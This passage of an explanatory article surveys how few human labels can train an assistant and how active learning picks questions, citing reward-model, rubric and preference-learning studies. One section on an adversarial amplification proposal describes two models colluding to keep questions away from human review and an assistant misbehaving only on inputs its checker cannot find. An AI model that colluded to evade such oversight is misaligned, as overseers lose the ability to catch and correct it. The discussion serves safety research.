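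Other experiments also found that the first gains require little data or few trained parameters. *Bits That Count* found that a single example was sometimes enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

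In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). But they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

Zhu and colleagues compressed their update with the same technique but had hundreds of thousands of questions to train on, so a small update does not imply a small training set. Measurements of how performance changes with the number of labels are more direct evidence for a label budget.

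### Scores at 70, 100, 1,000 and 12,000 labels

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. For each test prompt, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers, and the reward model picked one. A separate, well-trained reward model then scored the pick. The average score was 0.68 after training on 100 labelled pairs and 1.43 after training on 1,000.

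With 1,000 pairs, a small network trained on the language model's existing features scored almost as well as a reward model with every parameter trainable (1.43 against 1.49). On summaries of Reddit posts, the small network did slightly better (0.78 against 0.69). The features evidently contained much of the information needed to predict people's preferences. But these scores have no fixed maximum, so they cannot be converted into fidelity.

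Tao and colleagues also created artificial pairs by slightly altering the model's internal representations of the labelled answers. Expanding the data fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93 with 100 real pairs, and from 1.43 to 1.94 with 1,000. The expanded set of 100 still scored much lower than 1,000 real pairs alone. The method assumes that a small alteration would not have reversed the person's choice, which may be less safe for a verdict that depends on one detail, such as whether a tunnel will be late.

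Some methods use labels to derive a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers. The procedure in *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reached its stopping point after only 70 preference pairs. The paper attributes this to a small number of underlying criteria accounting for most human preferences.

In *CDRRM* (2026), a model that writes rubrics scored 85.6 on average after training on 1,000 samples and 86.0 after 12,000. At $400 per sample, the extra 0.4 points would have cost $4.4 million. A second model, which used the rubrics to judge answers, improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 samples but hardly at all between 3,000 and 20,000.

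*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But a larger reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts and is hard to compare with a set of verdicts on 500 different questions.

These results suggest that a few hundred to a few thousand labels can capture much of what people like in an answer. Pretraining is well suited to this task because the internet is full of people saying what they like. It may help less with a five-hour verdict, which may depend on something H discovered in the fourth hour.

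### When the careful verdict is a surprise

Pretraining should help least when careful verdicts differ from what a model would learn from its pretraining data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case. Its method for drawing out a model's abilities without human labels failed on pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, because nothing a model knows about good poetry would lead it to this preference.

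A few labels might have solved that problem, since the model presumably learned the word "sun" in pretraining and only has to learn that it matters. The problem is harder when the surprises have many different causes. Suppose the careful verdict differs from the pretrained model's first guess on 10% of the organisation's pool, for 50 equally common reasons. One might be that tunnels in a certain kind of soil run late, and another that a particular group of riders cannot use stairs.

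A random sample of 500 questions would contain about 50 of these surprises, which would illustrate only about 32 of the 50 reasons. Donoway and colleagues use a standard result, the coupon collector's problem, to describe how many random draws it takes to see every item in a collection. Seeing all 50 reasons would take about 225 surprises on average, or 2,250 random verdicts at a cost of $900,000. Even then, some of the reasons would have appeared only once.

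The verdict can also be surprising because H is wrong. In another experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five people labelled examples of a task on which pretrained models were much better than humans. Only 53.8% of their labels on the training examples were correct, and prompting a model with those labels did not bring out its full ability. To match such labels, a distilled model would have to unlearn correct answers, and its pretraining would make that harder.

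In the example with 50 reasons, about 450 of the 500 random verdicts would fall on questions where the pretrained model's first guess already matched H's answer. The organisation would have spent $180,000 on them.

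## How can the learner choose which questions to send to people?

In *active learning*, a learner uses the verdicts it already has to choose which question to ask next. The aim is to avoid paying $400 for an answer the model could have predicted. In one very simple case, the saving is very large.

### Questions on a line

Suppose every question in the pool asks whether a proposed bus line is worth building, and the questions differ only in expected riders per dollar. If the organisation sorts them by that number, the verdicts are "no" up to some point and "yes" from there on, so the model only has to learn where they switch.

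A learner that queries at random relies on luck to land queries near the switch. Suppose it places the switch at the lowest question that received a "yes". Its guess is off by more than 1% of the pool only if no query landed in the 1% just above the true switch. With n queries, the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ. Reducing it to 5% takes about 300 queries, which would cost $120,000.

Bisection starts with the question in the middle. If the verdict is "no", the switch, where the verdicts change, must be in the upper half, so the next query goes to the middle of that half. Seven queries narrow the switch down to 1/128 of the pool, for $2,800. Another ten would find the exact question.

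*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives this as one of the special cases in which the number of labels an active learner needs is only logarithmic in the number that random sampling needs. The paper's other example is a flat boundary between points spread evenly over a sphere.

However, one wrong verdict sends bisection into the wrong half, and it never comes back. If each verdict has a 10% chance of differing from the majority verdict, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Asking five times at each step and taking the majority raises this to 94%, and the 35 verdicts still cost only $14,000. But H probably finds the questions near the switch hardest, so the error rate there may be well above 10%.

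### Scoring the questions

Most pools have no obvious middle, because the questions differ in many ways at once. The learner usually gives each question an *acquisition score* and queries the highest-scoring one.

The simplest score is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

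When a model assigns probability p to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, the entropy of its prediction is 1 bit if p is 0.5, 0.47 bits if p is 0.9, and 0 if the model is certain. A learner that picks the question with the highest entropy therefore picks the one with p closest to 0.5. This method is called uncertainty sampling.

A model may predict 0.5 because it has not learned enough yet or because H's verdict really is a toss-up. To help tell these cases apart, the organisation could train a committee of four models on different random samples of its verdicts and look for questions on which their predictions differ.

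Counting the committee's votes ignores how confident each model is. *Mutual information* takes this into account. It is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

I = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

An active learner that uses this score follows a method called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The scores can rank the same questions quite differently:

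| Four models' probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Votes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | No preference | 0 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 2 to 2 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 bit | 2 to 2 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.88 bits | 3 to 1 | 0.41 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 4 to 0 | 0 bits |

When all four models give "yes" a probability of 0.5, a verdict cannot help the learner choose between them, because they all predicted it equally well. The question might compare two transit designs that are equally good, in which case the learner would spend $400 on a random answer. When two models give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, a "yes" raises the learner's confidence in the first pair from 50% to 90%. Entropy gives both questions the same score because the models' average prediction is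 0.5 in each case.

Mutual information measures only what a verdict would reveal about differences between the models, so it can miss errors they share. Four models built on the same pretrained network may have the same gaps. If all four assign 0.99 to "yes" and H would answer "no", the question ranks near the bottom on every score in the table. In the earlier example, H differed from the pretrained model on 10% of the pool, and some of those disagreements could easily be on questions that all four models get confidently wrong.

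### Errors avoided per dollar

A verdict can also be informative about something that hardly matters. A question about a ferry line may split the committee evenly, but if the pool contains no other questions about ferries, the answer improves only one prediction.

*Expected error reduction* scores a question by its effect on the rest of the pool. The learner assumes the verdict is "yes", retrains on it, and estimates how many errors would remain. It does the same for "no" and averages the two estimates, weighted by how likely each verdict is.

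Suppose 2,000 questions involve tunnels in clay, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on each. The expected number of errors is then 800. If a "yes" verdict on one question would raise the probability on the others to 0.8, expected errors would fall to 400. If a "no" verdict would lower it to 0.3, expected errors would fall to 600. The average after one verdict is 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 600, or 480, so the query reduces expected errors by 320, compared with at most half an error for the ferry question.

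This is close to what the organisation wants, since fidelity is an average over the pool, but it takes a lot of computation. Scoring all 100,000 questions would require 200,000 retrainings for each query. A learner could reduce that to 200 by shortlisting 100 questions by mutual information, and could estimate the errors on a sample of 1,000. The estimate also relies on the model's own probabilities, so if the model is overconfident, the estimate will show few errors to remove.

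If verdicts differ in price, the natural score is the benefit divided by the cost. If the tunnel verdict would take ten hours and cost $800, it would avoid 0.4 errors per dollar. A question about bus depots that would avoid 200 errors for $200 avoids one per dollar, so it should come first. The price is unknown until H has finished, but a model could predict it from how long earlier verdicts took. Dividing by cost is risky because it favours questions that H can settle quickly, which may be the same ones that a $1 fast label would have got right.

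### Choosing fifty at a time

These scores assume that each verdict arrives before the learner picks the next question. If the learner sent one question at a time, the project would take the full 2,500 hours however many people the organisation hired. If ten people worked through batches of 50, each batch would take 25 hours and the whole project 250. For the same reason, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, tested their selection methods on human preference data in batches of 50.

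Filling a batch with the 50 highest-scoring questions works poorly because similar questions get similar scores. All 50 might be about variations on the same tunnel. *BatchBALD* deals with this by calculating the mutual information for the batch as a whole.

For example, suppose the committee's four members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on each of two near-identical questions. Each question alone gives 0.53 bits, but the two together give only 0.74 bits, because the second answer mostly repeats the first. Replacing one of them with a question on which the members predict 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 raises the total to the full 1.06 bits, because the new question divides the committee differently.

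BatchBALD builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that increases the joint information most. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to capture at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch. Calculating the joint information exactly requires considering every combination of verdicts. Fifty yes-or-no questions have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so large batches need approximations.

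*BADGE* uses one model instead of a committee. For each question, it treats the model's best guess as the correct answer and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers describing how training on that answer would change the last layer of the network. The gradient's size grows with the model's uncertainty, and its direction depends on what the question is about. BADGE then draws questions at random, favouring those whose gradients are far from the ones already in the batch. This selects uncertain and varied questions, but like entropy, it can still pick toss-ups.

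*Core-set* selection chooses questions so that every question in the pool is close to at least one of them, as measured by the network's internal features. It does not use the model's predictions. A simple version repeatedly adds the question farthest from everything chosen so far.

That makes core-sets useful for finding mistakes the model is confident about. In the earlier example, seeing all 50 reasons for a surprising verdict took about 2,250 random verdicts. If the network's features happened to sort the pool into 500 groups of 200, with each reason in its own group, 500 verdicts, one per group, would be enough to find them all. In practice, the features may group questions by wording or city instead. The farthest questions can also be oddities, such as garbled text, whose verdicts don't help the model with the rest.

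### Choosing subquestions inside the tree

In amplification, the learner can also choose which parts of a question deserve careful work. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, an online post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes training a second model, the *adversary*, to predict how good the assistant's answer to a given question will be. People then work on the parts where the adversary predicts a bad answer.

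For simplicity, the proposal splits questions into only two subquestions at a time:

1. The system takes a question from the training set or from an adversary that generates questions.
2. H either answers it or writes two subquestions.
3. The adversary predicts how well the assistant would answer each subquestion.
4. The subquestion with the worse prediction goes back to step 2 for careful treatment, and the assistant answers the other one directly.
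5. H uses the two answers either to write a final answer or to ask two more subquestions, which go back to step 3.

With a little random noise in the adversary's scores, the system sometimes expands the subquestion that looked safer. Once the careful answer arrives, the adversary can also learn from how much worse the assistant's own answer was.

In the transit comparison, the adversary might predict that the assistant can estimate ridership but not the risk of a late tunnel. H would then split up only the tunnel question. If every question split into two, only one of each pair went to people, and the tree went five levels below the first question, people would work on 6 questions instead of 63.

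Unlike entropy, the adversary's score does not depend on the assistant's confidence. If the adversary has been trained on cases where the assistant failed on tunnels, it can flag a tunnel question that the assistant would answer with high confidence. But it needs such failures to learn from, and the 500 verdicts in the earlier example included only about 50.

Hubinger also hoped the adversary would make the assistant easier to inspect. A person could check an answer by unfolding the tree of subquestions behind it, but the work grows with the size of the tree. If the adversary always pointed to the faulty branch, the person could find the mistake without checking the other branches.

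A commenter on the post objected to sending exactly one subquestion to a person each time, because the assistant might be able to answer both, or both might be doubtful enough to need a person. The commenter suggested choosing at random for each subquestion separately, with a higher chance of sending it to a person when the adversary's prediction is worse.

The weights strongly affect how many questions people handle. If each subquestion has a probability q of being expanded, each expanded question leads to 2q more expanded questions on average. Over five levels, people would handle about 2.4 questions per tree at q = 0.3, 6 at q = 0.5 and 16 at q = 0.7. Because the probability of every choice is known, the system can correct for it later.

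The commenter wanted to merge the proposal's separate amplification, distillation and iteration steps into this one procedure. Hubinger replied that distillation trained the assistant further without more calls to H. He agreed that iteration could be merged, but warned that the confidence threshold would have to change over time, because the adversary predicts very poorly at first.

Neither the post nor the discussion below it contains experimental results. Hubinger listed several ways the scheme could make things less safe. Either model might become much stronger than the other. If both models had goals of their own, they could cooperate to make it extremely unlikely that anyone consulted H about a particular question. Even without cooperation, the assistant might misbehave only on inputs the adversary could never find, such as the factors of a very large number. He considered the last two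 problems unsolved.

Adding some random choices would help against cooperation between the models, but they could still hide deep subquestions. If every subquestion had at least a 1% chance of expansion, one five levels down that both models worked to hide could still have only a 1 in 10 billion chance of reaching H. A better safeguard would be to draw questions for review directly from all the subquestions the assistant has answered, as in Christiano's scheme for consulting people on a random fraction of cases.

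### When disagreement narrows the search

Learning theory gives some idea of how many labels any of these methods could save. One cautious strategy is to keep every candidate model that still fits the verdicts reasonably well and send people only the questions on which those models' predictions differ.

This works well if the candidates disagree on less of the pool as they improve. Let the best candidate be the one that most closely matches the process, and consider all the candidates that differ from it on at most a fraction r of the pool. Let Δ(r) be the fraction of the pool on which at least one of them differs from the best candidate. The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the largest value of Δ(r)/r over all r.

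On the line, every rival that disagrees with the true rule on at most 1% of the pool has its switch within 1,000 questions of the true one. So at most 2,000 questions are in dispute, and θ is at most 2, as the lecture notes *Active Learning* show. The disputed region halves each time the candidates' errors halve, which is why so few queries are enough.

The same notes give an example at the other extreme, where each rival differs from the best candidate on a single question and no two rivals differ on the same one. θ then equals the number of candidates. Each rival is nearly perfect, but together the rivals differ from the best candidate on almost every question, and each verdict eliminates only one of them.

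Dasgupta described a case of this kind in which positive answers are rare. Suppose the answer is "no" to every question outside one block of 200 neighbouring questions, and the block could be in any of 500 places. A "no" rules out one place. An active learner that tries the places in turn needs about 250 queries on average to find the block, and random sampling needs about 500. If the block were ten times smaller, both would need ten times as many. Active learning therefore saves at most half the queries here, whereas on the line it saved almost all of them. One known "yes" would change this, because the learner could search around it.

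More complicated rules tend to have larger coefficients. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) studies decision trees, which check a case's features one at a time, such as whether there is a tunnel and then whether the soil is clay. If no path through the tree tests the same feature twice, θ grows at most in proportion to (ln n)ʰ, where n is the number of cases and h is the height of the tree. For 100,000 cases, (ln n)ʰ is about 130 for a height of 2 and 1,500 for a height of 3, but the bound multiplies these figures by an unknown constant.

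Hanneke found that the disagreement coefficient, θ, determines the worst-case performance of A², an early algorithm that queries disputed questions and can cope with noisy labels. But in some problems where θ is large, a learner that chooses better among the disputed questions needs only a logarithmic number of queries, even though bounds based on θ suggest almost no saving.

### The limit set by noise

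How closely the best candidate matches fresh verdicts also limits the saving. Let ν be the rate at which it disagrees with them, and let ε be the extra disagreement the organisation will accept. If H's verdict is close to a toss-up on 20% of the pool and completely predictable on the rest, ν is a little under 10%.

Suppose H leans 55 to 45 towards one answer on the questions in the difficult fifth of the pool. A model that always predicts the other answer loses 10 points of fidelity on those questions, or 2 points over the whole pool. To detect a 10-point difference, the learner needs on the order of 1/0.1², or 100, verdicts on them. An active learner can ask only those questions, though this doesn't make each verdict more informative. Random sampling gets only a fifth of its verdicts from difficult questions, so it needs about 500.

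Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. In the worst case, any active learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε² labels, compared with dν/ε² for random sampling. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which the candidates produce every possible combination of answers. d is at most 20 for the earlier list of 2²⁰ candidates.

With ν = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and d = 20, the two expressions come to 500 and 5,000. The active learner could just fit within the $200,000 budget, whereas random sampling would cost $2 million. These numbers leave out constant factors, so the comparison matters more than the totals. Dividing one expression by the other gives a saving of at most about 1/ν:

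| Best candidate's disagreement ν | Largest saving | Random verdicts that 500 chosen ones could replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100-fold | 50,000 |
| 5% | About 20-fold | 10,000 |
| 10% | About 10-fold | 5,000 |
| 20% | About 5-fold | 2,500 |
| 30% | About 3-fold | 1,700 |

With the earlier noise ceiling of 82% to 90%, the best candidate would disagree with at least 10% to 18% of verdicts, and the largest saving would be between 5- and 10-fold.

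The limit applies to the worst arrangement of noise. If every verdict had the same 10% chance of departing from the majority verdict, repeated queries could settle each question, as in the bisection example, and the saving could be much greater. Adding candidates would not remove the limit, however. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a lower bound with the same ν²/ε² term even for problems in which one candidate always predicts the majority verdict.

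Algorithms can come close to the limit on some problems. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe one that goes through questions one by one and requests a label for each with a probability that depends on how much the remaining candidates differ on it. It weights the labels to correct the bias this creates. After T questions, it should do about as well as a learner that had all T labels.

For yes-or-no errors, the best earlier result of this kind used on the order of νT + d(log T)² queries. With ν = 0.1 and T = 5,000 questions, the νT term alone would use up 500 verdicts. With d = 20 and a constant of 1, the other term would add about 1,450. So even the good bounds do not guarantee a tenfold saving for a budget this small.

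*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) gives another upper bound, in which the term dν²/ε² is multiplied by roughly φ/(2ν + ε). Here φ is the fraction of the pool that the algorithm cannot yet predict with enough confidence. If φ is about as small as ν, the bound is close to the lower limit. If φ is near 1, the factor of 1/ν returns and the bound is no better than for random sampling.

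### Guarantees that depend on the questions

An organisation cannot use worst-case results to determine whether its own pool of questions is easy. Zhao and Jun give a guarantee that depends on the particular questions, for verdicts on which of two answers is better.

As Liu and colleagues explain, a standard model gives each answer a score and predicts that H prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first answer's score minus the second's. This probability is 50% when s is 0 and 88% when s is 2. If each score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, the weights can be estimated by logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

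Zhao and Jun want to learn the sign of s for every pair in the pool. Many earlier methods query the pair with the widest confidence interval for s, but the sign for that pair may already be clear. Suppose the estimate is 2 ± 1.5 for a pair of bus plans, 0.2 ± 0.6 for a pair of tram plans and 0.05 ± 0.1 for a pair of ferry plans. The bus interval is the widest, but it lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which plan H prefers.

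Uncertainty sampling would query the ferry pair because its estimate is closest to zero. Zhao and Jun instead propose querying the pair with the most *remaining uncertainty*, which is the half-width of the interval minus the size of the estimate. This is −0.5 for the buses, 0.4 for the trams and 0.05 for the ferries, so the learner would query the tram pair first.

The choice of query rule can greatly change how many labels the learner needs. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a different feature, and the gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. A method based on width keeps querying all the pairs about equally until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. A method based on remaining uncertainty stops querying the easy pairs and takes on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 2,000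 and 120.

Their formal guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm, which plans its queries in phases. The main term in its label count is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of V(z, λ)/s(z)²

Here λ describes how the learner divides its queries among the pairs. V(z, λ) measures how uncertain the estimated gap for pair z would be under that division, and s(z) is the true gap. The best division makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. If a gap is half as large, the learner must estimate it twice as precisely, which takes four times as many labels.

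Zhao and Jun compare ρ* with the matching quantity in a lower bound for every strategy with the same reliability. If no gap in the pool is larger than 2, ρ* is at most about 1.2 times that quantity. If gaps can be as large as 5, where H picks the same answer 99.3% of the time, the factor rises to about 19. The comparison leaves out logarithms, constants and the other terms in the guarantee.

Those other terms are too large to ignore here. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase to get a first estimate of the weights. For 100 pairs with 15 features and a 5% risk of failure, the formula for this phase alone gives almost 5 million labels. In their test on artificial data of that size, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with 75 warm-up labels. The algorithm in the proof also has to collect a second set of labels for all the pairs it has queried, because its confidence intervals are valid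 only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the answers.

The guarantee assumes that the weighted sum accurately models H's choices and that the learner can get independent answers by repeating a question. It is also stricter than the organisation needs, because it requires the learner to get the sign right for every pair. If H prefers one ferry plan 50.25% of the time, s is about 0.01. Unless the learner could infer this preference from other pairs, establishing it would take at least tens of thousands of verdicts and cost more than $10 million. Predicting the right plan instead of the wrong one would raise the model's fidelity on that question by half a percentage point.

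## Does choosing questions beat picking them at random?

In theory, at the noise levels assumed earlier, 500 chosen verdicts can replace at most 2,500 to 5,000 random ones, and on an unlucky pool they may save nothing. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots, chatbot replies and maths problems by training the same kind of model on the same number of labels and changing only how the questions were picked. Choosing questions sometimes saved most of the labels, but random selection often did just as well, and some popular selection rules did worse than random.

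### An early test with two-second clips

Christiano et al. tried active selection in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and an agent trained to earn the predicted reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results.

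The researchers used a committee of three reward predictors to choose pairs of clips. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this rule led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and wrote that, ideally, they would have estimated how much each answer would help the learner.

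Both versions collected comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long. This suggests that an organisation training a new assistant each round should ask fresh questions each round, even if it picks them at random.

A poorly chosen question wasted little time in these experiments, because contractors needed only 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. About 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation, so the researchers saw little to gain from using fewer. The longest experiments took about five hours of human time, as much as the organisation spends on one verdict.

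### Poor uncertainty estimates at the start

A selection rule relies on the learner's estimate of its uncertainty, which is least reliable when the learner has seen few labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of making this estimate on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each learner started with eight labelled pairs of movements, then selected 60 more to be labelled from a pool of 150,000. A program supplied the labels, some of them deliberately wrong.

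Zhou and Biyik measured how much probability each learner assigned to the correct choices in a separate test set, averaged over the whole learning process. Every learner that chose its questions did so using mutual information. The table gives the gain over random questions in the paper's units, which do not convert directly into labels saved.

| How the learner estimates its uncertainty | Gain from choosing | p-value |
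|---|---|---|
| Trains five separate networks | +0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Fits a bell curve around one trained network's settings | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Samples many possible settings for a network's last layer | +0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| Updates a range of plausible settings after each answer (a Kalman filter) | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Switches off random parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions helped three of the five learners. The Kalman filter, which Zhou and Biyik had developed for this purpose, gained only 0.01. With chosen questions, it scored 0.05 higher than the five networks did with theirs. Even with random questions, it beat the five networks with chosen ones by about 0.04. Changing the learner requires no extra verdicts, so the organisation should probably try that first.

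The Kalman filter was also well ahead before its first query. Zhou and Biyik suspect that several of the other learners had fitted the eight starting examples too closely. If so, those learners' first queries would have depended on chance features of the examples.

Simpler scores did worse than mutual information. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by entropy or by disagreement between sampled models, the two strongest learners no longer did better than with random questions. Disagreement was especially bad for the Kalman filter on two tasks, one with the robot hand and one in a large maze.

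Zhao and Jun also saw slow starts in their experiments on people's recorded choices between two chatbot replies. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a weighted sum of its features, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, uncertainty sampling lagged at first and later came close to the best method. D-optimal design picks questions that together estimate the weights as precisely as possible, without using the answers. It did well early but then improved little.

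Zhao and Jun's rule, which queries the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, did better than both and better than random selection. The organisation may never get past the early phase, because its whole budget is ten batches of 50. It would be safer to start with random or deliberately varied questions and use the model's uncertainty to choose them only later.

### Noisy questions and near-duplicates

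When a question stays uncertain because people disagree about it, more labels won't settle it. Zhou and Biyik repeated their 12 tasks with labels that an earlier project had collected from many human volunteers or workers. This time, none of the five learners did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the labels well. They think this happened because the labels came from people with different preferences, whom the learners treated as one person.

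The organisation could easily have the same problem, because it will probably need several people to act as H. If one of them cares most about cost and another about access for disabled riders, their verdicts on the same transit designs will differ. Without a record of who gave each verdict, a learner may treat a question as hard when each person has a clear answer. Recording each person's identity would let the model learn this difference, but it would then have fewer verdicts to learn from for each person.

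Choosing questions can still beat picking them at random when humans provide the labels, as Zhao and Jun's results on chatbot replies show. They also tested whether their reward model could pick the best of eight new replies to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their selection rule beat all five alternatives at three label budgets. The gains over D-optimal design were smaller than those over some other methods, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

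The two studies differ in too many ways to say why one found a benefit and the other did not. Zhao and Jun's learner started with the features of a language model, while Zhou and Biyik's had to learn from the positions and movements of robots. Zhao and Jun also used recorded choices with one fixed label per pair, so asking about the same pair again always gave the same answer, whereas a real person might change their mind.

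Even when the labels are sound, a learner can waste them on similar questions. Zhao and Jun showed this with an artificial pool of 60 easy pairs, each with its own unusual combination of features, and 40 hard pairs that were all similar to each other. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the hard pairs and learned little about the rest. Even with 20,000 labels, it did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

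The measure of success counts how many pairs the learner can confidently decide, so it favours methods that ask about varied pairs. But the organisation has a similar goal, since it wants correct predictions across its whole pool.

The same problem can arise when people label at uneven speeds, as contractors did in the 2017 experiments. Many of their labels could then come from a short stretch of training and cover similar situations. The researchers suggested this as one reason why, on Atari games, training on human labels often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer artificial labels.

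### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in these experiments, with equal or better results from as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. However, its method chooses which replies to compare, not which questions to ask. For every prompt, 30 language models each write a reply, the method picks two, and another language model judges them.

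The selection rules use an ensemble of small networks that estimates how good each reply is and how uncertain that estimate is. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting comparisons to train two other models, a chatbot and a reward model. They tested the chatbot on maths, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 0.506 and the reward model scored 0.290. The table shows how much each selection rule added to these scores.

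| Which two replies the judge compares | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that is likely to be good and one likely to be bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Replies from a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

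Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as too small to count. By that standard, comparing the most uncertain pair was worse than random for the chatbot and no better for the reward model. Trying to pick two excellent replies was worse than random for both. That approach helps find the best reply, but the chatbot learned little from seeing one good reply narrowly beat another.

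The rules that worked chose comparisons with a large gap instead. With 5,000 to 10,000 of these, the chatbot did better than with 60,000 random ones. The reward model improved more slowly, needing about 40,000 comparisons to match its performance on the full dataset without active selection. Active selection therefore reduced the number of comparisons needed by about a third for the reward model, compared with at least five-sixths for the chatbot.

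This is almost the opposite of uncertainty sampling. When one reply is clearly better, the outcome is easy to predict, and a hurried person or a cheap AI judge will usually get it right. The rule in the last row used no judge. It assumed the larger Qwen model's reply was better and still produced the highest average chatbot score, mainly because of one of the four tests. So the results support collecting many cheap comparisons with obvious winners more than spending $400 on each.

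The best rule also depends on which model will use the labels. The Qwen rule gave the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. Its advantage for the chatbot disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues used two other training algorithms. Random comparisons worked very well with those algorithms, but only in large numbers.

Verdicts in iterated amplification are expensive enough that an organisation has reason to keep them for training later models. It might choose questions using a small model, train a larger one on the verdicts, and replace that one a year later. Questions that were hard for the small model may be trivial for the later ones. A random sample avoids this problem because it represents the pool regardless of which model is trained on it. An organisation that expects to change models therefore has a good reason to pick at least some of its questions at random.

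Melikidze and colleagues saved labels but used more computation. Their method needed thirty models to answer every prompt before it selected two replies. For the organisation, this would mean generating 30 proposed answers to each transit question. That could still be cheap compared with a $400 verdict if the models can write plausible answers without H's help.

### Confident errors

A model that requests labels only for questions it is uncertain about will miss its confident mistakes. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this problem using maths questions with known answers. They let the model look up the true answers to 20% of the questions. For the rest, it wrote several solutions, and the most common answer served as the label, whether or not it was right.

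Training on these majority answers alone helped at first, but performance eventually collapsed. When the most common answer was wrong, training made the model more likely to repeat it, so the next set of labels contained more errors. Wang and colleagues prevented the collapse in one experiment by removing the wrong labels, which they could do only because they had the answer key.

They then compared several ways to use the 20% budget. The table gives average percentage scores on six maths tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

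| Questions that get a true answer | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| A random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% chosen by entropy of the model's answers | 22.53 | 31.54 | 36.88 |
| 20% chosen by the average probability of its solutions | 22.23 | 32.74 | 36.15 |
| 20% chosen by CARE, the new method | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

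The two standard scores stayed within about 1.5 points of random selection, sometimes above and sometimes below. CARE did much better, partly because it measures the value of a true answer differently.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions. Five give the answer 12, three give 15, and 15 is correct. With the majority answer as the label, training rewards the five wrong solutions and discourages the three right ones. The true answer reverses both. Wang and colleagues measure the size of the change with these steps:

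1. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
2. Subtract the average reward of the eight solutions from each reward and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Do the same with the true answer as the label.
4. Take the distance between the two lists of eight numbers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

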